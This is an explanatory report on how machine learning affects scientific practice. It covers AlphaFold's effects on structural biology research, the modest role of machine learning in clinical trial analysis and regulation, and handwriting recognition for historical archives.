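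A second study, by Sun and colleagues, supports the main finding with data that do not depend on the curators. They used text-mining software to find the genes named in titles and abstracts, and a language model to identify 248,191 papers that drew on structural knowledge. The share of these papers about genes with no experimental structure had been falling before 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend. The increase was 5.2 points when measured against papers that named genes but did not draw on structures.

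Early drug research has not shown a similar change. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules act on particular proteins and found almost no difference between solved and unsolved proteins. But the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so they could have missed an effect as large as the one on basic research. Companies also keep many of their tests private.

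A delay would not be surprising, because researchers need evidence that a protein plays a part in a disease before they test drugs on it, and biologists had published far less about the unsolved proteins. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill said that predicting structures is "only one piece of a very large puzzle".

### More structures, few extra papers

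AlphaFold could still give individual researchers an advantage. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on AlphaFold2 with others in structural biology, matching them on their earlier records. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher. But they published only 2.5% more papers, and their laboratories published 5.1% more. Researchers who built on other recent advances in the field had similar gains in papers. The Innovation Growth Lab did the study on commission, according to its *Impacts of AI in Science*.

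AlphaFold's users deposit nearly 50% more structures, yet the field's total has barely changed. If users account for a fifth of all structures and would have deposited about a third fewer without AlphaFold, it would have raised the total by only about 7%, which could easily go unnoticed in figures that vary from quarter to quarter. There may also be a selection effect, because a biologist with several structures under way has more reason to use AlphaFold, and matching on past output does not remove that difference.

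The small gain in papers suggests that a lack of structures was not the main limit on publication. One paper can report several structures, and biologists still need experiments to show what a protein does.

The economist Zhengyi Yu has also studied AlphaFold's effect on careers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that, in a 2024 version of the work, Yu found no increase in the number of papers adopters published, but found that they received 8% more citations. In the 2026 version, as Hill and Stein summarise it, highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and the gap in citations between the most and least cited researchers widened. These results suggest that AlphaFold can help researchers who are already ahead extend their lead, but they do not establish that structural biologists need it for their careers.

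### Towards new proteins or familiar ones?

Before AlphaFold2, structural biologists had for years devoted a shrinking share of their work to new kinds of protein. Sun and colleagues grouped proteins into clusters with sequences at least 70% identical and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same cluster more than a year earlier. The novel share fell by 1.2 percentage points a year until AlphaFold2's release and then stopped falling. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the level projected from the earlier trend.

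The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence and among papers that cite it. The second pattern is weak evidence by itself, because biologists working on unfamiliar proteins have the most reason to use AlphaFold. But if AlphaFold had merely attracted citations from projects that would have gone ahead anyway, papers that don't cite it should have become less novel more quickly, and Sun and colleagues found no clear break in those papers' trend. A larger doubt is that they compare the change with a straight line. A share cannot fall by the same amount every year indefinitely, so the decline might have slowed without AlphaFold.

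Mohnen and Gans reached almost the opposite conclusion. They followed about 530,000 proteins and measured AlphaFold's coverage of each one, the share of its residues that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They compared how deposits changed after the release for proteins with high and low coverage. Full coverage raised deposits by 41%, and further deposits on proteins already in the archive by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the ones biologists produced tended to be closer to proteins solved before 2017. Structures showing proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules became more common, while structures from new protein families and with new folds became rarer.

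AlphaFold's coverage is not random, because it does best on proteins with many known relatives, which biologists might have studied more in any case. Mohnen and Gans allow for this by letting proteins with different histories follow different trends, but only for characteristics they can measure. Other results are also evidence against a rush to well-predicted proteins. Hill and Stein found the small fall in average confidence scores, and report that the economist Jerry Qian found biologists moving away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes.

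| | Sun and colleagues | Mohnen and Gans |
|---|---|---|
| What they follow | Research projects | Individual proteins, year by year |
| What counts as new | No earlier structure from a 70% cluster | First structure of a protein, and its distance from solved relatives |
| What they compare | Trends before and after AlphaFold2 | Proteins with high and low coverage, before and after |
| Main result | Long decline in novelty stopped | More follow-up work, no rise in first structures |

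The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. If biologists deposited the same number of structures each year and the novel share stayed constant, Sun and colleagues would count that as a gain, because the share had been falling. Mohnen and Gans would find no increase if high-coverage and low-coverage proteins changed at the same rate. Their method also cancels out any effect that AlphaFold had on all proteins equally, so it could miss a general shift towards new proteins.

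The definitions of novelty also differ. A protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved relative can be novel by the 70% rule, even though that relative provides an excellent starting model for molecular replacement. Mohnen and Gans would place the protein close to existing knowledge. Biologists could therefore be solving more proteins that are new to the archive while staying near those they already understand.

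The result also depends on whether one counts structures or projects. Sun and colleagues count everything a team deposits on one day as a single project. Suppose one team deposits a new protein, and another deposits nine versions of a familiar protein, each bound to a different drug molecule. Half of the projects are novel, but only a tenth of the structures are. A rise in follow-up work can therefore look much larger in a count of structures than in a count of projects.

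Both teams also offer theories of why biologists choose one protein over another. Sun and colleagues define AlphaFold's benefit as a ratio:

r(z) = h_post(z) / h_pre(z)

Here z is a protein's distance from existing knowledge, and h_pre and h_post are the chances of success that a biologist expects without and with AlphaFold. If r rises with z, AlphaFold helps most with unfamiliar proteins and makes them more attractive to study. The growth of molecular replacement among proteins without solved relatives fits this account. Mohnen and Gans emphasise that a prediction also lowers the value of a first experimental structure, because the prediction already reveals much of what the experiment would show. If AlphaFold doubles the chance of success from 10% to 20% but halves the value of succeeding, the biologist has no more reason to try than before.

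Different baselines and definitions cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. Sun and colleagues found that novelty held up best among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence, whereas Mohnen and Gans found that high coverage made structures from new families rarer. Applying both definitions and both ways of counting to the same deposits would show how much of the disagreement is real.

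## Does analysing a clinical trial now require machine learning?

Analysing a clinical trial does not require machine learning. Statisticians can analyse most randomised trials with a comparison of averages or a simple regression, and regulators accept the results. Machine learning can make a trial somewhat more precise and the reading of biopsies more consistent, but neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires companies to use it. Statisticians test a drug the same way whether or not the company used AI to find it.

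### Why a simple comparison is enough

In a randomised trial, chance determines who receives the treatment and who receives a placebo or the usual care. Older patients, sicker patients and patients with some unmeasured genetic trait are equally likely to be in either group, so the groups do not differ systematically before treatment begins. Analysts therefore do not need the elaborate models used to correct for such differences outside trials, where doctors may give a drug mainly to their sickest patients.

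The basic estimate of a treatment's effect is the average outcome in the treated group minus the average in the control group. If the groups are the same size, its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is:

SE = 2σ / √N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients and N is the total number of participants. If blood pressure varies with a standard deviation of 16 points, a trial of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance alone would almost never produce a difference of 5 points.

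Statisticians also fix the main analysis before they see the results. If a drug does nothing and a team tries 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Regulators therefore want to know in advance which test will count. A team can use machine learning under this rule if it also fixes the model or training procedure in advance.

A regression can make the comparison more precise by using what doctors knew about the patients before treatment:

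outcome = a + b × treatment + c × baseline value

The treatment variable is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, so b is the estimated effect. The baseline value might be blood pressure at the start of the trial. The regression accounts for the variation in outcomes that the baseline value explains, which makes the estimate of b more precise. Statisticians call this analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA. According to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), a straight-line model is acceptable for estimating an average effect even if the true relationship is not a straight line.

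Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, re-analysed 50 trials with 29,094 participants. Across all the methods they tried, adjusting for covariates reduced the variance of the estimated effect by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. A trial could enrol fewer people by the same percentage and be equally precise. Any benefit from machine learning has to be in addition to this reduction.

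### Predicting each participant's outcome

The best-known use of machine learning in trial analysis is prognostic adjustment, which companies market under the name "digital twins". A model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would fare without the new treatment. The name is misleading, because no virtual patient replaces a real one and the trial keeps its control group. PROCOVA, a version developed by the company Unlearn, has three steps:

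1. The team trains a model on past patients who received a placebo or standard care. The model uses only information available before treatment starts, and its prediction for each patient is called a prognostic score.
2. The team measures the correlation ρ between predicted and actual outcomes, preferably in patients who played no part in the training, and uses it to calculate how many participants the trial needs.
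3. When the trial ends, statisticians add the score to the regression in place of, or alongside, the usual baseline values.

*Powering RCTs for marginal effects with GLMs using prognostic score adjustment* (2025) explains that the score enters the regression like any other covariate. Machine learning helps in the first step because it can find curved relationships and combinations of traits that a simple regression would miss.

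The saving follows from the formula for the standard error. A score with correlation ρ explains a share ρ² of the variance in outcomes and leaves 1 − ρ². The number of participants needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so:

N_adjusted = N × (1 − ρ²)

This assumes that the score predicts outcomes equally well in both groups. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 participants without adjustment.

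| Analysis | Correlation with outcome | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 1,000 |
| Ordinary baseline covariates | 0.4 | 840 |
| Learned prognostic score | 0.5 | 750 |

A team without machine learning would already have used the ordinary covariates, so the learned score saves only 90 more participants. A vendor could truthfully advertise a saving of 250, but that figure includes what the ordinary covariates save on their own. Saving 90 participants can still be worthwhile, since it would shorten recruitment by three months at 30 new participants a month.

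The correlation may be lower in the new trial than in past data, so Unlearn's procedure multiplies it by a safety factor. With a factor of 0.9, the correlation in the example drops to 0.45 and the trial needs 798 participants, 42 fewer than with ordinary covariates. Unlearn suggested a factor of about 0.5 for models tested only on the data used to build them. With that factor, the trial would need 938 participants, which is more than with ordinary covariates.

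A bad prognostic model does not bias the result. Its score depends only on information from before treatment, so randomisation balances it between the groups just as it balances age. EMA agrees that the risk of a false positive does not depend on how well the model predicts. But it also notes that the score's weights are fixed beforehand and may suit a different population, whereas an ordinary regression fits its weights to the patients in the trial. If outcomes vary roughly linearly with the baseline values, the learned score offers no gain over ordinary regression.

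Results from real trials have been modest. Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, applied PROCOVA to a finished trial of 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease. The scores correlated with the trial's two measures of decline at 0.36 and 0.305. They reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and the team estimated that the trial could have used 5 to 10% fewer participants. These figures compare the scores with no adjustment, so they do not show what the scores add to ordinary covariates. The reduction is slightly smaller than the median that Shao and colleagues found for continuous outcomes, although the trials differ. The study came from Unlearn and the drug company AbbVie, which ran the trial.

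Prognostic scores may be more useful in rare diseases, where a trial cannot easily recruit more people. *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients* re-analysed a trial in spinocerebellar ataxia type 2, an inherited disorder of movement. Scores based on records of untreated patients narrowed the uncertainty, but the treatment's effect was still not statistically significant.

Machine learning may also help when the useful information is in an image, which an ordinary regression cannot use directly. According to the company Owkin, the EMA has issued a letter of support for two deep-learning models that predict survival in mesothelioma and liver cancer. Trials could adjust for these predictions as they do for age. The relevant comparison is between the model's score and what a pathologist already records about the tumour.

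### Does machine learning predict better than regression?

Prognostic adjustment needs machine learning only if machine learning predicts patients' outcomes better than regression does. Researchers usually compare the two by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the predicted event than to a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

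*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies, published between January 2016 and August 2017, that had tried both machine learning and logistic regression, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The studies contained 282 comparisons of the two methods. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the other 137, machine learning performed better on average, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. These comparisons had flaws, such as unclear testing or different predictors for the two methods, which may explain much of the apparent advantage.

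The review's estimate of no difference between machine learning and regression is imprecise. If regression has an AUC of 0.75, the estimate is compatible with an AUC from 0.71 to 0.78 for machine learning, and a gain of 0.03 would matter in some trials. The review is also dated, since 22 of its 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer. It left out images and other data with very many variables, where deep learning is strongest, but it remains good evidence about the modest tables of age, symptoms and blood tests that most trials collect.

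Later reviews have not overturned this finding. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that no method is best for every dataset, but that regression often works better on clinical tables because they are small and noisy, with few predictors. They cite a study in which a random forest, which averages many decision trees, needed more than 20 times as many events per predictor as regression to perform stably. In the studies Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, the median was only eight events per predictor.

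*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen a blocked artery. The mean AUC was 0.83 for regression (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models came from different patients, so the results are not directly comparable, but a team that chose machine learning could evidently do much better or much worse than one that chose regression.

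Shao and colleagues tested two machine learning methods, targeted minimum loss estimation (TMLE) and debiased machine learning, on the trials themselves. Both train a model on the trial's own data to predict outcomes, then correct the estimated treatment effect for errors in the predictions. The table shows results with all available covariates. Its middle columns compare each method with an unadjusted analysis for continuous outcomes.

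| Method | Effect became significant | Effect lost significance | Software failed on yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCOVA | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Debiased machine learning | 7% | 4% | 12% |
| TMLE | 5% | 3% | 4% |

The true effects in these trials are unknown, so a newly significant result may not be correct. The machine-learning methods were also no more precise than ANCOVA. They came close to its precision in trials with more than 500 participants and generally did worse in small ones. The failures mostly involved rare events, which can be missing altogether from the part of the data used for training.

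These methods had no data from past patients, so the comparison does not directly test PROCOVA. It is relevant to a variant in which the team learns the prognostic score from the trial's own participants. *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (2025) equates that variant with TMLE.

### Models that fail in the next trial

A prognostic score is useful only if it still works on patients in a new trial. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether predictions held up across five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, which used the same symptom scale and collected similar information. The team used 217 variables from 1,513 patients to predict whether each patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks.

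They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the proportion of patients in remission whom the model identifies correctly and the same proportion for patients not in remission. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
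| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The last row is the most discouraging, because more varied training data should have helped. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patient groups were too different, that the trials did not collect the right information, or that outcomes depend heavily on local circumstances. Remission rates ranged from 24% in the trial of older adults to 47% in the trial of adults having their first episode.

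The problem also affects regression. The main model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables, and Christodoulou and colleagues would have classified it as such. Random forests showed the same pattern, with more overfitting. If the baseline data contain little stable information about who will recover, changing the algorithm will not add any.

A later study was more successful. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission after three months was 63.5% in one direction and 65.7% in the other. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study. The earlier models predicted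 outcomes at four weeks and did not use tests of memory and thinking speed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

Even these models would only slightly reduce the number of participants a trial needs. They predicted symptom levels at three months fairly well, but one of the most important predictors in the larger group was the starting level, which an ordinary regression can include. They predicted the percentage change in symptoms poorly, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.20 in the other group. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.20 reduces the number of participants needed by only 4%.

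Other results are mixed. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, built a five-variable model of depression that held up in nine outside samples, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.73. But the model estimated how depressed people currently were, which is easier than predicting how they will respond to treatment. In the review *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, performance fell in all four studies that tested their models on outside data, in one case from 78.9% to 59.3%. In kidney disease, 136 of 169 AI studies had no clearly identifiable independent test data, according to *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*.

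The risk for a trial is enrolling fewer participants before anyone knows whether the score will work. Suppose a team expects the score to have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and wants a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect, so it enrols 750 people instead of 1,000. If the correlation turns out to be 0.2, the trial needed 960 participants, and its chance of detecting the effect drops to about 82%. If the team had also included ordinary covariates with a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, the chance would be at least 86%. For this reason, *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026), which extends prognostic scores to outcomes such as survival time, recommends using the score in addition to ordinary covariates.

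### Finding out who benefits most

A trial's main result is an average, but doctors would like to know which patients gain most. For a patient with baseline characteristics x, the quantity of interest is:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and E means the average over all patients with those characteristics. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, so a model has no right answers to learn from. A causal forest, a machine-learning method designed for this problem, gets round it by comparing groups of similar patients:

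1. The program draws a random set of participants and divides it into two halves.
2. It uses the first half to build a decision tree. At each branch it looks for the characteristic, such as age over 60, that best separates patients with a large treatment effect from those with a small one.
3. It sorts the second half into the finished tree and compares treated with untreated patients at the end of each branch. Using fresh patients matters because the first half would exaggerate the differences that led the program to choose those branches.
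4. It repeats this for thousands of trees. To estimate the effect for a new patient, it gives the most weight to participants who often end up on the same branch.

A regression can also estimate different effects for different patients, but the analyst has to specify which characteristics to examine. A causal forest is most useful when there are many candidate characteristics and no strong theory about which ones matter.

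Neither method can make up for having too few patients. In the blood-pressure trial above, the standard error of the average effect was 1 point. If half the participants are women, the standard error of the difference between the effects in women and men is 2 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 4,000 participants instead of 1,000. Companies plan most trials to detect the average effect, so these trials can usually detect only large differences between subgroups. A forest that searches dozens of characteristics also has many chances to find false differences.

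Studies that predict who will respond to treatment often don't show which treatment would suit a patient best. A prognostic characteristic predicts a patient's outcome regardless of treatment, while a predictive one shows that a patient will do better on one treatment than on another. For example, people with mild depression may recover more often on every drug, so knowing that a patient's depression is mild would not help a doctor choose between two drugs. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a systematic review, found that most studies did not formally separate the two kinds of characteristic. The most direct evidence of drug-specific prediction came from one research group, whose models trained on patients taking escitalopram explained almost none of the variation in outcomes among patients taking nortriptyline, and vice versa. This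 suggests that some of what the models learned was specific to the drug.

Researchers can use a causal forest to identify a subgroup of patients to study next. To confirm the result, they can run a second trial in which they name the subgroup in advance and compare its average outcomes between the trial arms.

### Reading biopsies and scans

The case for machine learning is stronger when someone has to judge an image to measure the outcome. The clearest example is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. Pathologists examine a liver sample under the microscope and score fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen cells from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. Even experts often disagree on the scores, especially for inflammation and swollen cells.

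Such disagreement means that trials need more participants. Suppose 30% of treated patients and 20% of control patients truly improve, but the reader misjudges 15% of patients at random. The measured rates will be 36% and 29%, so the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7. The trial then needs about 2.4 times as many participants as it would with perfect readings. Reducing the error rate from 15% to 10% would cut the required number of participants by about 27%, roughly three times the proportional saving from the learned score in the earlier example.

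AIM-NASH, a tool made by PathAI, is designed to make the scores more consistent. One neural network marks features such as fat and swollen cells on a digital image of the sample. A second network, trained on scores from ten expert pathologists, converts the pattern of those features into the usual grades. A pathologist then accepts or rejects each grade. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool* reports that 59 pathologists supplied more than 100,000 training annotations, from over 5,000 biopsies in nine large trials.

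EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI tested AIM-NASH. Two pathologists scored each biopsy, and a third settled any disagreements. PathAI then compared the scores from individual pathologists and from AIM-NASH with this reference. It measured agreement using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the final study, AIM-NASH was no worse than individual pathologists on fat and scarring, within a margin set in advance, and better on inflammation and swollen cells.

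This is good evidence that the tool outperforms a pathologist working alone. It does not show that MASH trials need machine learning, because the reference was a panel of three people, and companies already use such panels. AIM-NASH lets a trial get more consistent scores from one pathologist. The test also could not show that the tool is more accurate than the panel, because any difference between them counted against the tool.

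Trials that measure outcomes on scans may also still need human readers. In the liver-lesion contest described earlier, the best program missed nearly all of the smallest lesions on scans taken without dye, so a trial that relied on such scans would need people to look for small new lesions.

### Choosing the participants

The EMA's opinion also lets companies use AIM-NASH to decide who can join a trial. MASH trials often admit only patients whose biopsy scores are within a set range, so an inconsistent reader will wrongly admit some patients and wrongly exclude others.

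Prediction models could also select patients by their expected outcome. If a trial needs 300 heart attacks to reach a clear answer and 20% of eligible patients will have one, it must enrol 1,500 people. If a model can identify patients with a 40% risk, 750 are enough. The model does not have to use machine learning, as doctors have long used simple risk scores for the same purpose. A trial of high-risk patients also gives less information about lower-risk patients who might take the drug.

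Selecting patients who are likely to respond to the treatment is riskier, as the schizophrenia trials show. If the model's predictions do not carry over to the new trial, the trial will exclude suitable patients for no benefit. A failed model does less harm as a covariate than as an entry test, because a covariate does not change who is enrolled.

Choosing eligibility criteria involves a similar compromise. Narrower criteria make patients more alike and the average effect easier to detect, but the result applies to fewer people. Researchers can use machine learning on hospital records to estimate how many patients each criterion would exclude, but whether those patients would be safe in the trial remains a medical question.

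### What regulators permit and what they expect

Regulators permit several uses of machine learning, but they expect more of companies that use it than of those that do not.

| Practice | Regulators' position |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for ordinary baseline characteristics | FDA recommends it, if the plan names them in advance |
| Adjusting for a score learned from past patients | EMA permits it for continuous outcomes, if the company can justify the advantage |
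| Scoring MASH biopsies with AIM-NASH | EMA permits it, with a pathologist reviewing every score |
| Showing that an AI model is credible | FDA's draft guidance would expect it when AI results support a regulatory decision |

The first row comes closest to a general expectation, and an ordinary regression satisfies it. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*, the FDA's 2023 guidance on adjustment also allows prognostic scores that the company fixed before seeing who received which treatment.

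In its opinion on PROCOVA, the EMA accepted the method but declined to recommend any single method. It said companies should compare PROCOVA with ordinary adjustment, and with no adjustment, before choosing. The agency did not approve a standard way of building the prediction model, so each company has to show that its own model works.

EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH is narrower still, covering only the current version of the software and one model of slide scanner. Major changes might require a new review. This was the first such opinion EMA had issued on an AI-based method.

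In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. Under the proposal, companies would assess an AI model's credibility according to its purpose and the risk involved (Craven, 2025, *AI in drug development*). Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, sees a move from general encouragement of AI towards explicit expectations. Those expectations apply to companies that have chosen to use AI. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the guidance as a draft.

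The main new document of 2026 is a set of ten guiding principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs, released jointly by the FDA and EMA in January. Their stated purpose is to "inform, enhance, and promote" such use (FDA, 2026). They encourage the use of AI but do not require anyone to use it in place of a regression.

Uptake is harder to measure. The FDA reports a "significant increase" over the past few years in drug applications with AI components. But the AI may be used for anything from laboratory work to manufacturing and monitoring side effects, so the increase does not show how many companies used machine learning to analyse a trial.

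At a meeting with industry statisticians in May 2026, statisticians from Europe's drug regulators said they see only a few submissions that combine several measurements into one prognostic score, and not many that use machine learning. The minutes were published by EFSPI (2026), the European federation of drug-industry statisticians. Academic guidance also treats machine learning as optional. *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials*, a practical guide to trials that randomise whole schools or clinics, discusses it under a heading about its future role.

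The regulators at the meeting had two main objections. They found combined scores hard to interpret, particularly if every company invents its own. Some also doubted that better adjustment justifies smaller trials, since a trial must also provide evidence about safety and subgroups. In the earlier example, a trial of 1,000 people gives the drug to 500. If none of them has a certain serious side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A prognostic score can't lower this limit, which rises to about 0.8% in a trial of 750 people, where only 375 get the drug.

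The industry statisticians replied that a score used only to improve precision need not be interpretable. They also argued that other ways of making trials smaller, such as admitting a narrower range of patients or changing the outcome measured, may be worse for science. In response to the first objection, they suggested that companies could develop shared scores by training models together and publishing the definitions.

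## Do scholars in the humanities need machine learning?

Most scholars in the humanities do not need machine learning, because they interpret texts, pictures or objects that they can examine themselves. A historian who wants to search millions of handwritten pages usually does need it, and so does anyone who wants to read a carbonised scroll too fragile to open. People can restore inscriptions and break old ciphers without it, but they now often do so faster or better with it.

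Digital humanities is the use of computers to study history, literature, art and other products of human culture. Much of it, such as online editions, maps and databases, involves no machine learning. Machine learning is most useful for large collections, for example when a historian follows a family through thousands of parish registers. A critic doing close interpretation, by contrast, might ask why the narrator of one novel is unreliable and answer by arguing from particular passages in that book. Critics have no agreed score for ranking such arguments, so it is hard to say what a performance requirement would mean for them.

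### How a program reads handwriting

Handwritten-text recognition turns a picture of a page into text that a computer can search. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, built a system for the records of England's royal courts. Scribes wrote these in Latin and abbreviated about half the words. The letters i, n and m are usually just one, two and three identical short strokes. The process has four steps:

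1. **Line detection.** A neural network finds the line on which each row of writing stands. The program cuts out a strip around it and straightens the strip.
2. **Recognition.** A second network, trained on lines that people have transcribed, moves along the strip. At each position it estimates the probability of every character and of a "blank" that separates characters. The program merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so "aa-nn-n-o" becomes "anno", Latin for "in the year".
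3. **Language correction.** The program favours readings that contain word pairs common in similar documents. A general language model can then correct the text further.
4. **Human correction.** Someone compares the result with the picture and fixes the remaining mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues trained their recogniser on 3,602 lines and tested it on 427 others. It got 20.6% of words wrong. Using word pairs reduced this to 17.8%. Corrections by Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that received the text but not the picture, reduced it to 11.9%. By the team's estimates, experts needed at least 335 hours to transcribe and check all the lines.

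Gemini's corrections also made the remaining errors harder to notice. In four lines from an older roll, the recogniser made ten errors, but nine were easy to understand or obviously nonsense. Only four errors remained after Gemini's corrections, but three could mislead a reader. The team therefore advises users to keep the uncorrected version beside the corrected one.

### What an error rate means for a search

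The usual measure of a transcription is the character error rate:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters that the program replaces with wrong ones, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number in the correct text. If a program reads "parish church" as "parich chuurc", it has replaced one character, added one and left one out. The correct phrase has 13 characters including the space, so the rate is 3/13, or 23%.

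The rate can exceed 100%, because a program can add any amount of text. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) reports a rate of 1,693% for one small model on 17th-century Spanish marriage records.

Suppose an archive mentions someone with an eight-letter surname 100 times. If errors fall at random and each one replaces a letter, the chance that the program reads the whole name correctly is (1 − CER)⁸, where CER is the character error rate. The last column is for a search that also accepts names with one wrong letter.

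| Character error rate | Mentions found by exact search | Mentions found if one letter may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 | More than 99 |
| 3% | 78 | 98 |
| 8% | 51 | 87 |
| 28.5% | 7 | 29 |

A tolerant search recovers many of the missing names but also returns other people with similar names. Errors in real archives cluster on damaged pages and in difficult handwriting, so a search may find nearly everything in one register and almost nothing in the next. A historian who gets no results therefore cannot conclude that the person was absent from the records.

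A rough transcription is still useful for finding documents. At an error rate of 8%, an exact search for a person's name has about an 88% chance of finding a document that contains it three times. Rough transcriptions are less suitable for counting words, because an apparent rise in the use of a word may only reflect clearer handwriting in later years.

*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes a system that transcribes the medieval registers of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris and recognises 88% to 94% of characters. By the same formula, an exact search would find 36 to 61 of every 100 mentions of an eight-letter word.

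### Specialised tools and general models

Transkribus is one of the most widely used platforms for transcribing historical documents, according to *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026). Users can choose a ready-made recogniser or train one on their own pages. General language models that accept images need no training examples and have improved quickly.

In March 2025, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) compared such models directly with Transkribus. Boillet and colleagues summarise the evidence from this period as showing that general models could compete with specialised systems on modern English handwriting but were clearly worse on German, multilingual and historical documents.

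Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* reports a test on 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, of about 200 words each. The model got 4.4% of words wrong, or about nine per document. Not counting errors in punctuation and capitalization, it got 1.3% wrong, or fewer than three per document.

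The table compares this test with two others of the same model. The figures for Transkribus are the blog's general estimates.

| Test | Material | Specialised system | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative History | English handwriting, 18th and 19th centuries | 8% of characters wrong, or about 3% after training on similar pages | 1.7% of characters wrong |
| Boillet and colleagues | Handwriting from many languages and periods | 49.1% of characters wrong | 28.5% of characters wrong |
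| Zhang and colleagues | Medieval legal Latin | 17.8% of words wrong | Unusable for 11 of 20 cases, 20 to 94% of words wrong in the rest |

Gemini did well on English, which is probably plentiful in its training data. On the court records it returned nothing for two cases and made-up text for nine. Ready-made recognisers for medieval handwriting got at least 60% of the words in these records wrong. Training on the same kind of handwriting helped, but Boillet and colleagues did not train the specialised systems on the collections they tested. They also scored whole pages, so a program that reads two columns in the wrong order gets a high error rate even if it recognises every letter.

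The testers had a stake in the results. Boillet and colleagues work for a text-recognition company, and the historians behind Generative History develop transcription software that uses language models. Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the failures on legal Latin may no longer occur.

Language models can also reduce the work of correcting transcriptions by hand. Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* compares Gemini's transcription with those of two other models and has a person check only the words on which they differ. In a text of 10,060 words, checking about 4% of them caught 106 of 139 errors. The other 33 went unnoticed because all three models had made the same mistake, such as correcting the writer's "Mooss" to "Moose".

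### When an archive is too large to read

The archive of English court records contains about 11 million pictures, each with at least 20 lines. A trained reader can take about five minutes to transcribe one line. At that speed, transcribing 220 million lines would take more than 9,000 person-years. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only a few dozen scholars can read the script, and 40 of them working full-time would need about 230 years.

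Because of the archive's size, historians need machine learning for any question that involves searching all of it, such as finding every case about a stolen book. They don't need it to study one trial or to estimate from a sample of cases how often juries acquitted.

Volunteers are an alternative when many people can read the script. By early 2025, the US National Archives had recruited thousands to type up handwritten documents, according to American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?*. Few volunteers could help with abbreviated legal Latin.

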